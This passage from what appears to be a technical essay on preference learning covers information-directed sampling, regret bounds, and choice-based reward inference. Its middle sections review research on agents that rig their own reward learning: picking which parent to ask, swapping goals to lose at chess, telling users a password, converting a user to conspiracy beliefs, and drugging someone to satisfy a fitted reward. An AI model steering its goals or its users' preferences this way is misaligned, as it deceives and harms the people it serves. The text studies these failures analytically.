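What these rules lack is a way to weigh lost reward against knowledge gained. *Information-directed sampling*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, does this by choosing the probabilities π of the available actions so as to minimize

Γ(π) = (expected regret of this step)² / (expected information from this step)

Both expectations use the current posterior. Some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, which makes it easy to find. Mixing is necessary because a rule that maps each posterior to one fixed action can get stuck. If the agent learns nothing from that action, the posterior stays the same and the rule selects the same action again.

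In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the information is how much the next observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about φ and θ together. With a flat prior, a yes and a no are equally likely, so the answer to a question has an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Some of that would remain even if the program knew θ exactly, since an owner with θ = 0.7 still answers no three times in ten. This remainder averages 0.5 nats over the prior, so the answer provides 0.193 nats about θ. The first parcel sent with a courier provides the same amount about φ.

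At the first step with two couriers, the better one is worth 0.593 on average, and whichever one the program picks has an expected value of 0.5. Acting therefore has an expected regret of 0.093, compared with 1.593 for asking.

| First action | Expected regret | Information (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a parcel | 0.093 | 0.193 | 0.044 |
| Ask the owner | 1.593 | 0.193 | 13.1 |

The program sends a parcel. It learns as much from that as from a question and loses far less.

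This changes as it gets to know the couriers. After α + β has reached some large n in the Beta distribution for a courier's φ, another parcel provides only about 1/(2n) nats, while an unasked question still provides 0.193. Write Δ₀ and g₀ for the regret and information of a parcel, and Δ₁ and g₁ for those of a question. Setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the probability of asking:

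p = Δ₀/(Δ₁ − Δ₀) − 2g₀/(g₁ − g₀)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both couriers deliver nine parcels in ten by noon. The program starts to ask when it has sent nearly sixty parcels with each. Once each courier has delivered 89 parcels out of 98 on time, the two terms are 0.089 and 0.052, and the program asks with a probability of 0.037, or about once in 27 steps. As the answers come in and Δ₀ falls, it asks less often. Nobody has to set a schedule for this.

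One weakness of the ratio is that it does not depend on the number of steps left, so the program would ask just as readily if the shop were closing after ten more parcels. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long horizons, where this does little harm.

The other weakness is that the rule can choose a useless question. All questions have the same regret, so the rule picks the one that gives the most information about θ, which is generally one about the courier the program has asked about least. If a courier's parcels arrive before noon exactly half the time, that courier is worth 0.5 whatever the owner says. But a first question about this courier still gives 0.193 nats of information about θ, compared with about 0.02 for a twenty-first question about one of the two leading couriers, so the program will ask about this courier instead.

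Russo and Van Roy's original rule avoids this waste by counting only information about *which action is best*. They illustrate the difference with a shop that may show a customer any set of products and earns the value of the one the customer picks. Showing everything is always best, so there is nothing worth learning. If the shop follows a rule that also rewards information about all of the customer's tastes, it will still hide the favourite product to find out which comes second, then hide both to find out which comes third. Jeon and Van Roy describe information-directed sampling as seeking information in a reward-sensitive manner, but in their version reward affects only how often the agent asks, not what it asks about.

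### How much regret the proofs allow

Regret at one step equals the square root of the ratio times the information gained, simply because of how the ratio is defined. Summing over steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Jeon and Van Roy's Theorem 6, which holds for any agent:

Regret(T) ≤ √(sum of the expected ratios) × √(total information gained)

An agent's total loss can be large only if it loses a lot for each unit of information it gains or has a lot left to learn. For the Beta-Bernoulli problem, the total information is at most |A| ln(4T), where |A| is the number of couriers and questions combined.

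That leaves the ratios. Since information-directed sampling minimizes the ratio after every possible history, its ratio is no larger than that of any other rule, and it is enough to bound the ratio of a rule that is easier to analyze. Jeon and Van Roy use a modified Thompson sampling that picks a courier in the usual way and then, with a small probability ε, asks about that courier instead of sending the parcel. For small ε, they bound the sum of this rule's ratios by

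|A|T/ε + 32ε²T²

The first term is large when the rule seldom asks, and the second when it asks a lot. For T greater than |A|, they set ε = √(|A|/T) and obtain Theorem 9:

Regret(T) ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4)

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Neither Thompson sampling nor any agent with a fixed exploration phase can match that. But the bound is almost uninformative over any horizon that anyone will run. With 16 couriers and 16 questions, it is about 9.5 million after a million steps, while an agent that only asked questions would lose 1.8 million over the same period. The bound falls below the loss from never asking, which is 0.30 a step, only after about 4 × 10¹² steps.

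Much of this slack comes from the choice of ε. Setting ε = ¼(|A|/T)^(1/3) instead balances the two terms, and the rest of the proof then gives

Regret(T) ≤ √(6 ln(4T)) × |A|^(5/6) × T^(2/3)

which beats never asking after about 3 × 10⁸ steps. That is still a long time for a shop, but it is shorter by a factor of more than ten thousand, and it uses nothing beyond Jeon and Van Roy's own lemmas.

The exponent 2/3 also appears in *partial monitoring*, an older theory of agents that do not see their rewards. A standard example is apple tasting, in which a seller can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting it, and then cannot sell it. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, sort all partial monitoring problems with finitely many actions and linear rewards into four classes by their worst-case regret over n steps. Up to logarithmic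 factors, this regret is zero in trivial problems, of order √n in easy ones, of order n^(2/3) in hard ones and proportional to n in hopeless ones. A problem is hard when the agent can learn what it needs, but only through actions that lose a substantial amount of reward each time. The shop would be a hard problem in this sense even if the program knew φ, and not knowing φ can only increase the worst-case regret.

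The exponent comes from cases like that of two couriers whose values to the owner differ by a small gap d. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/d² questions, and failing to do so loses up to dT. At T = 1,000,000 and d = 0.01, both are about 10,000, which is T^(2/3), and no rule can avoid a loss on that scale, either from asking questions or from choosing the wrong courier. Kirschner and colleagues prove that a version of information-directed sampling that replaces the prior with confidence sets achieves the best possible rate in every class without needing the class as an input. They draw on an earlier result that minimizing the ratio of squared regret to information also brings the ratio of cubed regret to information, which governs hard problems, within a factor of two of its minimum.

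Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true regret of their rule is of order √(|A|T), as in an ordinary bandit. This is plausible for the average over a flat prior, which is what they study, because gaps as small as 0.01 are rare under that prior and the agent's average loss is correspondingly smaller. With the two punctual couriers, even the crude plan of first asking a fixed number of questions had an average regret of about 1.5√T when the number suited the horizon. But the conjecture can't hold as a guarantee for every possible owner, because that would contradict the n^(2/3) limit. A designer who is worried about the particular owner the agent will meet should therefore expect the slower rate.

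### Sixteen arms

The evidence for the conjecture comes from one simulation. Jeon and Van Roy ran three agents on ten random instances of the Beta-Bernoulli problem with 16 arms and averaged each agent's regret. The first agent used information-directed sampling. The second explored for 3,200 steps, enough to try each of the 32 actions 100 times, and then exploited. The third explored for 16,000 steps, enough to try each action 500 times, and then exploited.

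Both explore-then-exploit agents lost heavily while exploring. Half of their exploratory steps were questions, with an average regret of 1.80, and half were pulls of an arm chosen regardless of reward, with an average regret of 0.30. The agent with the shorter exploration phase should therefore have lost about 3,400 during it, and the other about 16,900. An agent that never asked a question would take about 11,000 steps to lose 3,400. After exploration ended, both agents' regret grew more slowly for a while, then grew linearly again. Jeon and Van Roy report that even after 500 trials of each action, the agent had not found the best arm in a significant number of instances.

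The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly like the square root of time, clearly more slowly than T^(3/4). Jeon and Van Roy plot it next to a reference line of 16√t, which reaches about 2,000 after 16,000 steps. An agent on that line would need about 2,800 steps to have less total regret than an agent that never asks, compared with the trillions of steps in the theorem.

The experiment supports the claim that the rule works far better than the proof guarantees, but ten instances of one problem cannot establish a growth rate. The comparison also favors information-directed sampling, because neither competitor's exploration phase was chosen to suit the horizon and neither competitor asked adaptively, for instance by dropping an arm once it had clearly fallen behind. Jeon and Van Roy write that only information-directed sampling achieves square-root growth in this problem, but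 their two competitors could not have achieved it, since a fixed exploration phase guarantees linear growth eventually.

### When looking one step ahead misleads

Information-directed sampling looks only one step ahead. It weighs the regret of the next step against the information gained, on the assumption that a good trade-off now leads to good decisions later. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, tested this assumption on problems small enough to compute the best policy. Their agent chooses between two coins, sees whether it wins, and discounts future rewards. It knows that the world is in one of two states but not which.

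When the coins are mirror images, so that each toss gives the agent equal information about both, information-directed sampling matches the optimal policy exactly. It does worse when one coin is fair and the other is biased in an unknown direction. Suppose the biased coin wins with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.99. The optimal policy keeps trying the biased coin until the probability that its chance of winning is 0.7 has fallen to about 4 per cent. Information-directed sampling gives up at about 14 per cent. If the two biases are equally likely at the start, the optimal policy gives up after four more losses than wins, and information-directed sampling after three. The fair coin provides no information, so an agent that has given up never finds out whether it was wrong. Hirling and colleagues find that the regret of information-directed sampling nevertheless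 grows at the same logarithmic rate as the optimum.

They also tried changing the exponents in the ratio to give information more weight. This improved the results for most pairs of coins but made the agent explore too much for others. The best setting depended on the coins and the discount factor, so a designer who does not know the coins cannot know which setting to use.

More serious failures occur when information is useful only in combination. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) gives two counterexamples for an agent that only has to identify the best arm and always takes the action that gives the most immediate information about it. In one, the agent knows that the first arm is not the best, but pulling it twice reveals which arm is. The first pull provides no information, so the agent never makes it, and instead needs a number of pulls that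 grows with the number of arms. Putting regret into the ratio would not help, because this arm also has the lowest reward. The example depends on an arm that changes its behaviour after two pulls, which the bandit alignment problem does not allow.

The arms in the other counterexample do not change. Pulling arm 1 reveals where a second special arm is, and pulling that one reveals the best arm, so two pulls are enough. With seven arms, pulling arm 1 provides 0.18 nats of information about the best arm, while pulling any other arm provides at least 0.27, because it might be the second special arm. An agent following the one-step rule therefore starts by guessing which arm that is. Russo and colleagues prove that, with seven or more arms and an agent that has to be nearly certain of its answer, this takes at least 2.5 pulls on average instead of 2. In their simulations with ten arms and longer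 chains of clues, a neural network they trained to plan its pulls needed fewer pulls than the one-step rule.

The bandit alignment problem has the same kind of trap at time zero. A yes about a courier counts in that courier's favor if the courier delivers by noon and against it if not, and the program does not yet know which. Under flat priors, neither a single answer nor a single delivery changes the probability that any particular courier is the best, however many couriers there are. Russo and Van Roy's original rule counts only information about the best action, so it would score every first step at zero and have no ratio to minimize. If the program breaks the tie by sending a parcel, a question about that courier then has some value. With two couriers, the program would ask it with a probability of about 0.06 under the original rule, but would wait for dozens of parcels under Jeon and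 Van Roy's version. Their version avoids the initial tie because it counts learning about φ and θ separately, before the two can be combined. For the same reason, it later leads the program to ask about couriers whose value no answer could change.

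## Can the agent gain by steering what it learns about preferences?

In the bandit alignment problem, an agent gains nothing by choosing its questions to get particular answers, because θ already has its true value at time zero and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. For example, if every affordable courier delivers in the morning, the shop's program will earn more if the owner wants morning deliveries, but it can't expect to gain by wording its questions to draw out a yes.

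### Why a Bayesian agent cannot push its own beliefs

Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action and o the observation that follows. Bayes' rule gives the posterior after o:

P(θ | h, a, o) = P(θ | h) P(o | θ, h, a) / P(o | h, a)

Before acting, the agent does not know which o it will see, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by P(o | h, a). The weights cancel the denominators:

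Σ_o P(o | h, a) P(θ | h, a, o) = P(θ | h) Σ_o P(o | θ, h, a) = P(θ | h)

The last sum equals one because, for any θ, some observation must occur. The expected posterior therefore equals the present probability for every action a. Applying this at each step shows that, under any policy, the agent's expected posterior at any later time equals its prior. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. The derivation assumes that choosing action a neither changes θ nor provides evidence about it.

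Suppose the program thinks the owner equally likely to want morning or afternoon deliveries, and can ask a neutral question or a leading one.

| Question | Chance of yes if the owner wants mornings | Chance of yes if the owner wants afternoons | Probability of mornings after a yes | Probability of mornings after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Leading | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

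The leading question gets a yes nine times in ten, but the program expects that, so a yes barely moves it and a rare no moves it a lot. Both questions leave the average at 0.50. The leading question is simply less informative, and an agent that pays for each question has a reason to avoid it. (The average is the agent's own. If the owner is more suggestible than the response model allows, an outsider could predict which way the program's beliefs will drift.)

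The agent would not gain by misleading itself, because the reward in Jeon and Van Roy's model depends on θ and not on the agent's beliefs about θ. The same is true of the assistance game, whose reward parameters Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "static".

### A child asks a parent

Some agents do gain by steering what they learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents with a rule that assigns probabilities to different reward functions based on everything the agent has done and seen. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function the rule ends up selecting. Armstrong and colleagues call such a rule a learning process and write P(R | h) for the probability it gives to reward function R after a complete history h.

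A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if R depends only on the environment μ, which here means everything outside the agent, including people. There must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every complete history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

An agent with such a process learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. At the end of a history, the process assigns a probability to each possible reward function, and these probabilities define a weighted average of the reward functions. The process is unriggable if, from any point in a history, the expectation of this average over everything that might still happen is the same for every policy.

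Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the argument already given for θ. With μ in place of θ, the expected value of P(μ | h) equals the present probability of μ, whatever the policy. The expected value of P(R | h) is therefore the sum over μ of P(R | μ) times the present probability of μ, which does not depend on the policy.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 for a child who ends up with it and 1 for a child who ends up with medicine. In BD, one of four possible environments, the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor".

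| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, ½ each | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, ¼ each | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent reveals it. The child expects 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

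If the child knows that the environment is BD, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, since 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would have been better under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

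The case with four equally likely environments passes the test for unriggability, because each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor". But there is no fact about the right career for the child to learn, because no single assignment of careers to environments fits both parents' answers. If the mother answers "banker", the child is certain that banking is right, and BD is one of the environments it might be in, so banking must be right in BD. If the father answers "doctor", medicine must be right in BD by the same reasoning.

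The partial converse is that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. An agent behaves the same way with either process. Armstrong and colleagues construct the counterpart explicitly for the four-environment case. In BB the reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which is worth 14.5. In DD it is the reverse, worth −3.5. In BD and DB it is an equal mixture, worth 5.5. After the mother answers "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, as before. The counterpart is mathematically sound, but its reward function in BB penalizes being a doctor, which neither parent's advice did. The theorem guarantees that some fact could play the role of the child's goal, but not that it is the fact the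 designer had in mind.

Unriggable processes that can still be influenced generally become riggable once the agent can get extra information, as Armstrong explains in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. Suppose a sibling tells the child beforehand what each parent would answer. In three of the four environments at least one parent favors banking, and the child can choose to ask that parent, so the expected reward rises from 5.5 to (3 × 10 + 1)/4 = 7.75. Under the uninfluenceable counterpart, the same tip leaves the expected reward at 5.5.

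### Losing at chess on purpose

The same gap between the two conditions can let an agent reverse its goal. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that swaps the goals but not the sides. The process is unriggable, because the goal "white wins" has probability one half whether or not the agent presses the switch. But an agent that presses it always ends up with the goal of making its own side lose, which is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 60 per cent of its games with either color when trying to win, and none are drawn, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.6 to nearly 1.

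Unriggability fixes how often each goal comes up on average, but not which goal goes with which side of the coin, and the agent exploits that freedom. An uninfluenceable process would not allow this, because heads is the same fact about the world whether or not the agent has pressed the switch. Heads would therefore have to lead to the same goal either way.

### The gridworld experiments and a counterfactual remedy

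Armstrong and colleagues also put the child's problem on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. If it has asked nobody, its goal is an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

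They compare a standard agent, which uses this learning process as it stands, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is the one it would have learned by following a default policy of walking east. The default leads to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Both agents learn by trial and error.

| Agent's prior | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
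|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four environments equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

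When the mother is certain to answer "banker", the standard agent knows what she will say but still goes to ask her, because only an actual answer can settle its goal. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents are certain to answer "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, because it expects more reward from a goal that is half banker than from one that is entirely doctor.

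The optimal policies on such a small grid are easy to work out by hand. The 1,000 training runs for each setting confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them, but they don't show how often larger systems would behave this way. The 2.45 also depends on the designers' choice of default. If the default policy had been to walk west, the father's answer would have counted as correct and the standard agent would have scored 5.2.

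The counterfactual construction works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has nothing to manipulate. If its instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If its instruction refers to what the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so provides no evidence about what it wants to know. Formally, the goal in each environment μ comes from running the default policy π there:

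P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The remedy requires designers to choose the default well and define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but designers often want to be able to modify it.

An agent that communicates can influence answers especially easily. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a bot that gives access to any user who types the right password. At first it only checks what users type. Once it can send messages to ask for the password, it can also tell users what the password is, and it earns more reward by doing so. Jeon and Van Roy rule this out by assuming that nothing the agent does can change the answer probabilities, which is a doubtful assumption about people.

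### Preferences that change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that people often form preferences while making choices and answering questions. More people favor a medical treatment when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates. After a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their original preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference also influences it. A shopkeeper who has never thought about delivery times may have no θ for them until the program asks.

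Some apparent changes in preferences are compatible with a fixed θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a person who tries different arrangements of a desk to see what works. A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like will misread these experiments as changes of taste. If it models the person as still learning, it can treat θ as fixed but not yet known to either of them.

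Preferences that change for reasons unrelated to the agent are also harmless in principle. Let θ be the whole sequence of the owner's preferences (θ₁, θ₂, …), already determined at time zero. The agent then has more to learn, but the martingale derivation is unchanged.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove what learners can achieve in this situation. Nature fixes a sequence of preferences before play. In each round the person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then receive the same reward and, unlike in the bandit alignment problem, the assistant observes it. Neither player starts with an understanding of how the other will behave, so they have to develop a way of signaling as they go. The measure of loss is

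(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward earned)

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. Up to logarithmic factors, this loss grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, using algorithms that run in reasonable time. If the two players agree beforehand on a code in which the person's actions can spell out a policy for the assistant, the rate improves to √T, which is the best possible. The factor 0.63 means that the players could satisfy the guarantee and still fall short of the best pair by more than a third in every round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that grows appreciably more slowly than T, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different (RP and NP) are the same.

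The guarantee depends on nature choosing the sequence in advance. It can fail if nature picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. For example, take three possible preferences and a person with only two signals, where the assistant earns 1 if it names the current preference and 0 otherwise. In hindsight, at least one preference came up in no more than a third of the rounds, so fixed policies that ignored it and gave each of the others its own signal would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But during learning, the players choose their policies independently given the past. The assistant can then name a preference correctly with probability above one half only if it usually reads some signal as that preference. With two signals, this is possible for at most two preferences, so there is always one that the assistant names correctly at most half the time. Nature can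 pick that preference every round, and over T rounds the players lose at least T/6 compared with the best fixed policies. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the loss is at least T(N − 2)/(2N).

This bound compares the players with the full reward of the best pair, not with 63 per cent of it. Against the lower standard, the argument proves nothing for three preferences, since 0.63 × 2/3 is only 0.42, but it still gives linear regret for five or more. The bound also treats nature as an adversary that picks whichever preference the players handle worst. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to the interaction, but it leaves open how well an assistant could do with ordinary people, whose preferences do not change adversarially.

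Low regret would not be reassuring if the assistant could shape the user's preferences. Regret is measured against the preferences the user ends up with, so an assistant that made its user easy to please would have low regret.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this danger in a decision process where an action can change the person's θ as well as the state of the world. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He gives the first exposure a reward of −100, but it makes him a believer, and he gives each later exposure +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his rewards, as he feels them at the time, will convert him if it has at least three steps. The initial −100 would have no effect on the long-run average that Jeon and Van Roy's agent maximizes.

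Judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the start would protect him if he started as a skeptic. But if he was already a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind. This rule can also lead a system to change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates each step of that life at −10.

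They compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages influence a person might object to or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, and for Bob only doing nothing qualifies. Better learning would not help, because they already assume that the system knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them.

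### What a fixed parameter leaves open

Shortly before *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* came out, Armstrong debated whether a fixed θ deals with manipulation with Rohin Shah, who was then writing a paper about assistance games. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong says that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because nearly all the difficulty is in the assumption connecting behavior to preferences. Suppose an AI assumes that people know what they want and act on it with some random error. If it can predict that a person given heroin will ask for more, it may conclude that giving them heroin is a good way to satisfy them.

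Shah replied by distinguishing two designs. In the first, an estimator updates by a fixed rule and an actor maximizes the estimator's output. If the actor understands the world better than the estimator does, the actor will learn to trick the estimator. In the second, an assistance game, a single agent maximizes expected reward under its own prior. An optimal policy cannot push that agent's beliefs in a predictable direction, because doing so would violate the martingale property, which Shah calls conservation of expected evidence. The agent might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and draw the wrong conclusion, but it would not do so to manufacture evidence. Shah accepted that the reward has to stay fixed within an episode, and that the policy could be a poor one for a person whose preferences really did change.

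Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the agent does not need to trick anyone. Suppose it knows that people refuse heroin when asked first, but want it once they have had it. One fixed reward function fits both facts. It rewards withholding heroin from a person whom the agent asks first and giving heroin to a person whom it drugs first. An agent that finds this function plausible can drug the person while updating correctly. Excluding all reward functions of this form would be a mistake, because many ordinary preferences have the same form. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and they want an operation only if they have consented to it. Armstrong also imagined a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI argue for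 strawberries but would not let it force heroin on anyone, yet a fixed θ can describe both cases in the same way.

Shah said he had claimed only that an optimal policy does not rig learning relative to its prior. He agreed that a complicated enough reward function can account for any behavior, and that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the difference between strawberries and heroin. Armstrong acknowledged that he had misunderstood the original claim, but warned that a designer might give an AI even odds on whether people want cake or death and have it update on whatever the programmer says. That looks like a prior with an update rule, but the AI can rig it by getting the programmer to say "death".

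Shah describes the mathematical guarantee correctly, but Armstrong is right that it covers less than it seems to. Suppose the shop's owner wants afternoon deliveries but would come to want morning ones after thirty parcels sent with a courier who delivers before noon nine times in ten. Each of those thirty parcels is worth 0.1 to the owner and each later one 0.9, while a parcel sent with a courier who delivers before noon half the time is always worth 0.5. If θ stands for the owner's whole disposition, including how it responds to experience, then θ is fixed at time zero and the program's beliefs about it are a martingale. A program that maximizes the owner's satisfaction at the time of each delivery will still choose the morning courier whenever it expects to send more than sixty parcels in total. The calculation is the same whether the owner discovers the advantages of early deliveries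 or gives up complaining about them.

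## What do a person's choices reveal if the person is wrong about the environment?

In the bandit alignment problem of Jeon and Van Roy, answers depend only on θ, so a shop owner who is badly mistaken about couriers gives the same answers as a well-informed one with the same θ. This is reasonable because the program's questions are about outcomes, such as whether a parcel should arrive by noon.

Suppose the program instead asks the owner which of two couriers to use. Courier A delivers 90 per cent of its parcels by noon and courier B delivers 20 per cent. The owner wants morning deliveries but believes the rates are reversed, and so picks B. If the program has the true rates and assumes the owner knows them too, it will conclude that the owner wants afternoon deliveries and will avoid couriers that usually deliver by noon.

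Answers to questions about outcomes can also reflect mistaken beliefs. The owner may want parcels to arrive by noon only because she thinks her customers are at home in the morning. If they are out until lunchtime, her honest "yes" to noon delivery reflects that mistake as well as her preference. An answer is free of beliefs about the world only if the person wants the outcome for its own sake.

### Three ways to score a path

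Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study agents that learn from choices between short stretches of behavior, a common kind of data in training from human feedback. Each stretch, or partial trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions that ends in some state s_T. The response model gives each one a score, and the person chooses between two scores as Freedman and colleagues' teachers choose between two utilities, with β = 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores:

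- The *partial return* is the reward collected along the path, Σ r(s_t, a_t).
- The *cumulative advantage* is Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)]. Here V* is the best total reward available from a state, and Q* is the best total available after taking a particular action there. Each term measures how far an action falls short of the best one.
- The *bootstrapped return* is Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T), the reward collected plus the future reward the person expects from the final state. V need not be accurate.

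In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. Path A takes one step and path B takes two, so their partial returns are −1 and −2. To calculate the other two scores, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the seventh. Path A goes left and path B goes right. One person knows the row ends in a wall. Another wrongly believes it wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The scores below leave out the treasure's reward, which both routes eventually collect.

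| Score | Person's belief | Path A | Path B | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Either | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage | Wall | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cumulative advantage | Wraps around | 0 | −3 | A |
| Bootstrapped return | Wall | −7 | −5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | Wraps around | −2 | −5 | A |

Partial return favors A even for someone who can see that A leads away from the treasure, though a real person would be unlikely to choose it. The other two scores, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return, lead to the same choices as each other here. When two paths start in the same state and every move turns out as the person expects, the cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, which cancels when the paths are compared.

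What an agent concludes from a choice depends on how it interprets the choice. Suppose the person believes the row wraps around and picks A. If the agent knows about the wall and interprets the choice as reflecting cumulative advantage, it assumes that the person knows about the wall too. In a walled row, stepping left can be the best move only if there is a large reward on the left, so the agent infers one. An agent that acts on this inference will push against the left wall forever.

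An agent that assumes bootstrapped returns estimates r and V separately. It can attribute the choice to a high V in the first cell while keeping r at −1 per step. It then acts using only r and its own knowledge of the grid, so it goes right. The data can separate r from V because V depends only on where a path ends. If two paths reach the same cell, one in one step and the other in two, V cancels, and the person's preference for the shorter path reflects the loss from the extra step, whatever the person believes about walls.

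### The Alignment Theorem

The goal is to learn what the person wants over an infinite future, but nobody can compare infinite futures directly. Marklund and Van Roy therefore use two axioms to study when choices between short paths determine preferences between *lotteries*, here meaning probability distributions over infinite trajectories.

1. *Reward representation.* There is a reward function r such that the person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected discounted reward is at least as high, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.
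2. *Alignment.* There is an imagined future, consisting of a policy π and transition probabilities P, such that the person weakly prefers one short path to another exactly when they weakly prefer the first path followed by the imagined future to the second path followed by the imagined future. In this future, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on the starting state.

By the Alignment Theorem, these axioms imply that there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the person's preferences between short paths. They also imply that in any such pair, r expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. This second result makes the method useful, since neither axiom requires the imagined future to be realistic.

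The proof shows where the false beliefs go. Let r̄ be the average reward that the person expects in the long run. The score of a path can be written as

Σ [r(s_t, a_t) − r̄] + Ṽ(s_T)

where Ṽ adds up the expected future differences from r̄. The person's beliefs affect Ṽ, which the agent discards, and r̄, which is a single number subtracted from every step. Subtracting the same number from every step does not change how infinite futures rank.

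The condition on long-run shares means that the person thinks no short path has permanent effects. If the person thinks that one path might permanently wreck the robot, the expected long-run average depends on the path, and no finite V can represent the loss. Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state to extend the theorem to people who ignore the future altogether. The same method would cover someone who treats the wreck as a finite loss, but not someone who cares about the unlimited future in the way the first axiom describes and expects the damage to last.

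### One goal, two beliefs

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. Each step in that corner is worth 1, and each step anywhere else is worth 0. Both people expect the robot to move one square closer nine times in ten and otherwise stay put. The first knows the walls are solid, while the second believes the grid wraps around.

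They disagree most about the other corners. The first person thinks the goal is eight moves from the bottom left corner and expects the trip to take about 8.9 steps, while the second thinks it is two moves away and expects about 2.2. Both expect 4.4 steps from the center. When choosing between two equally long paths that avoid the goal, one ending in the center and the other in the bottom left corner, the first person picks the center 99 per cent of the time and the second picks the corner 90 per cent.

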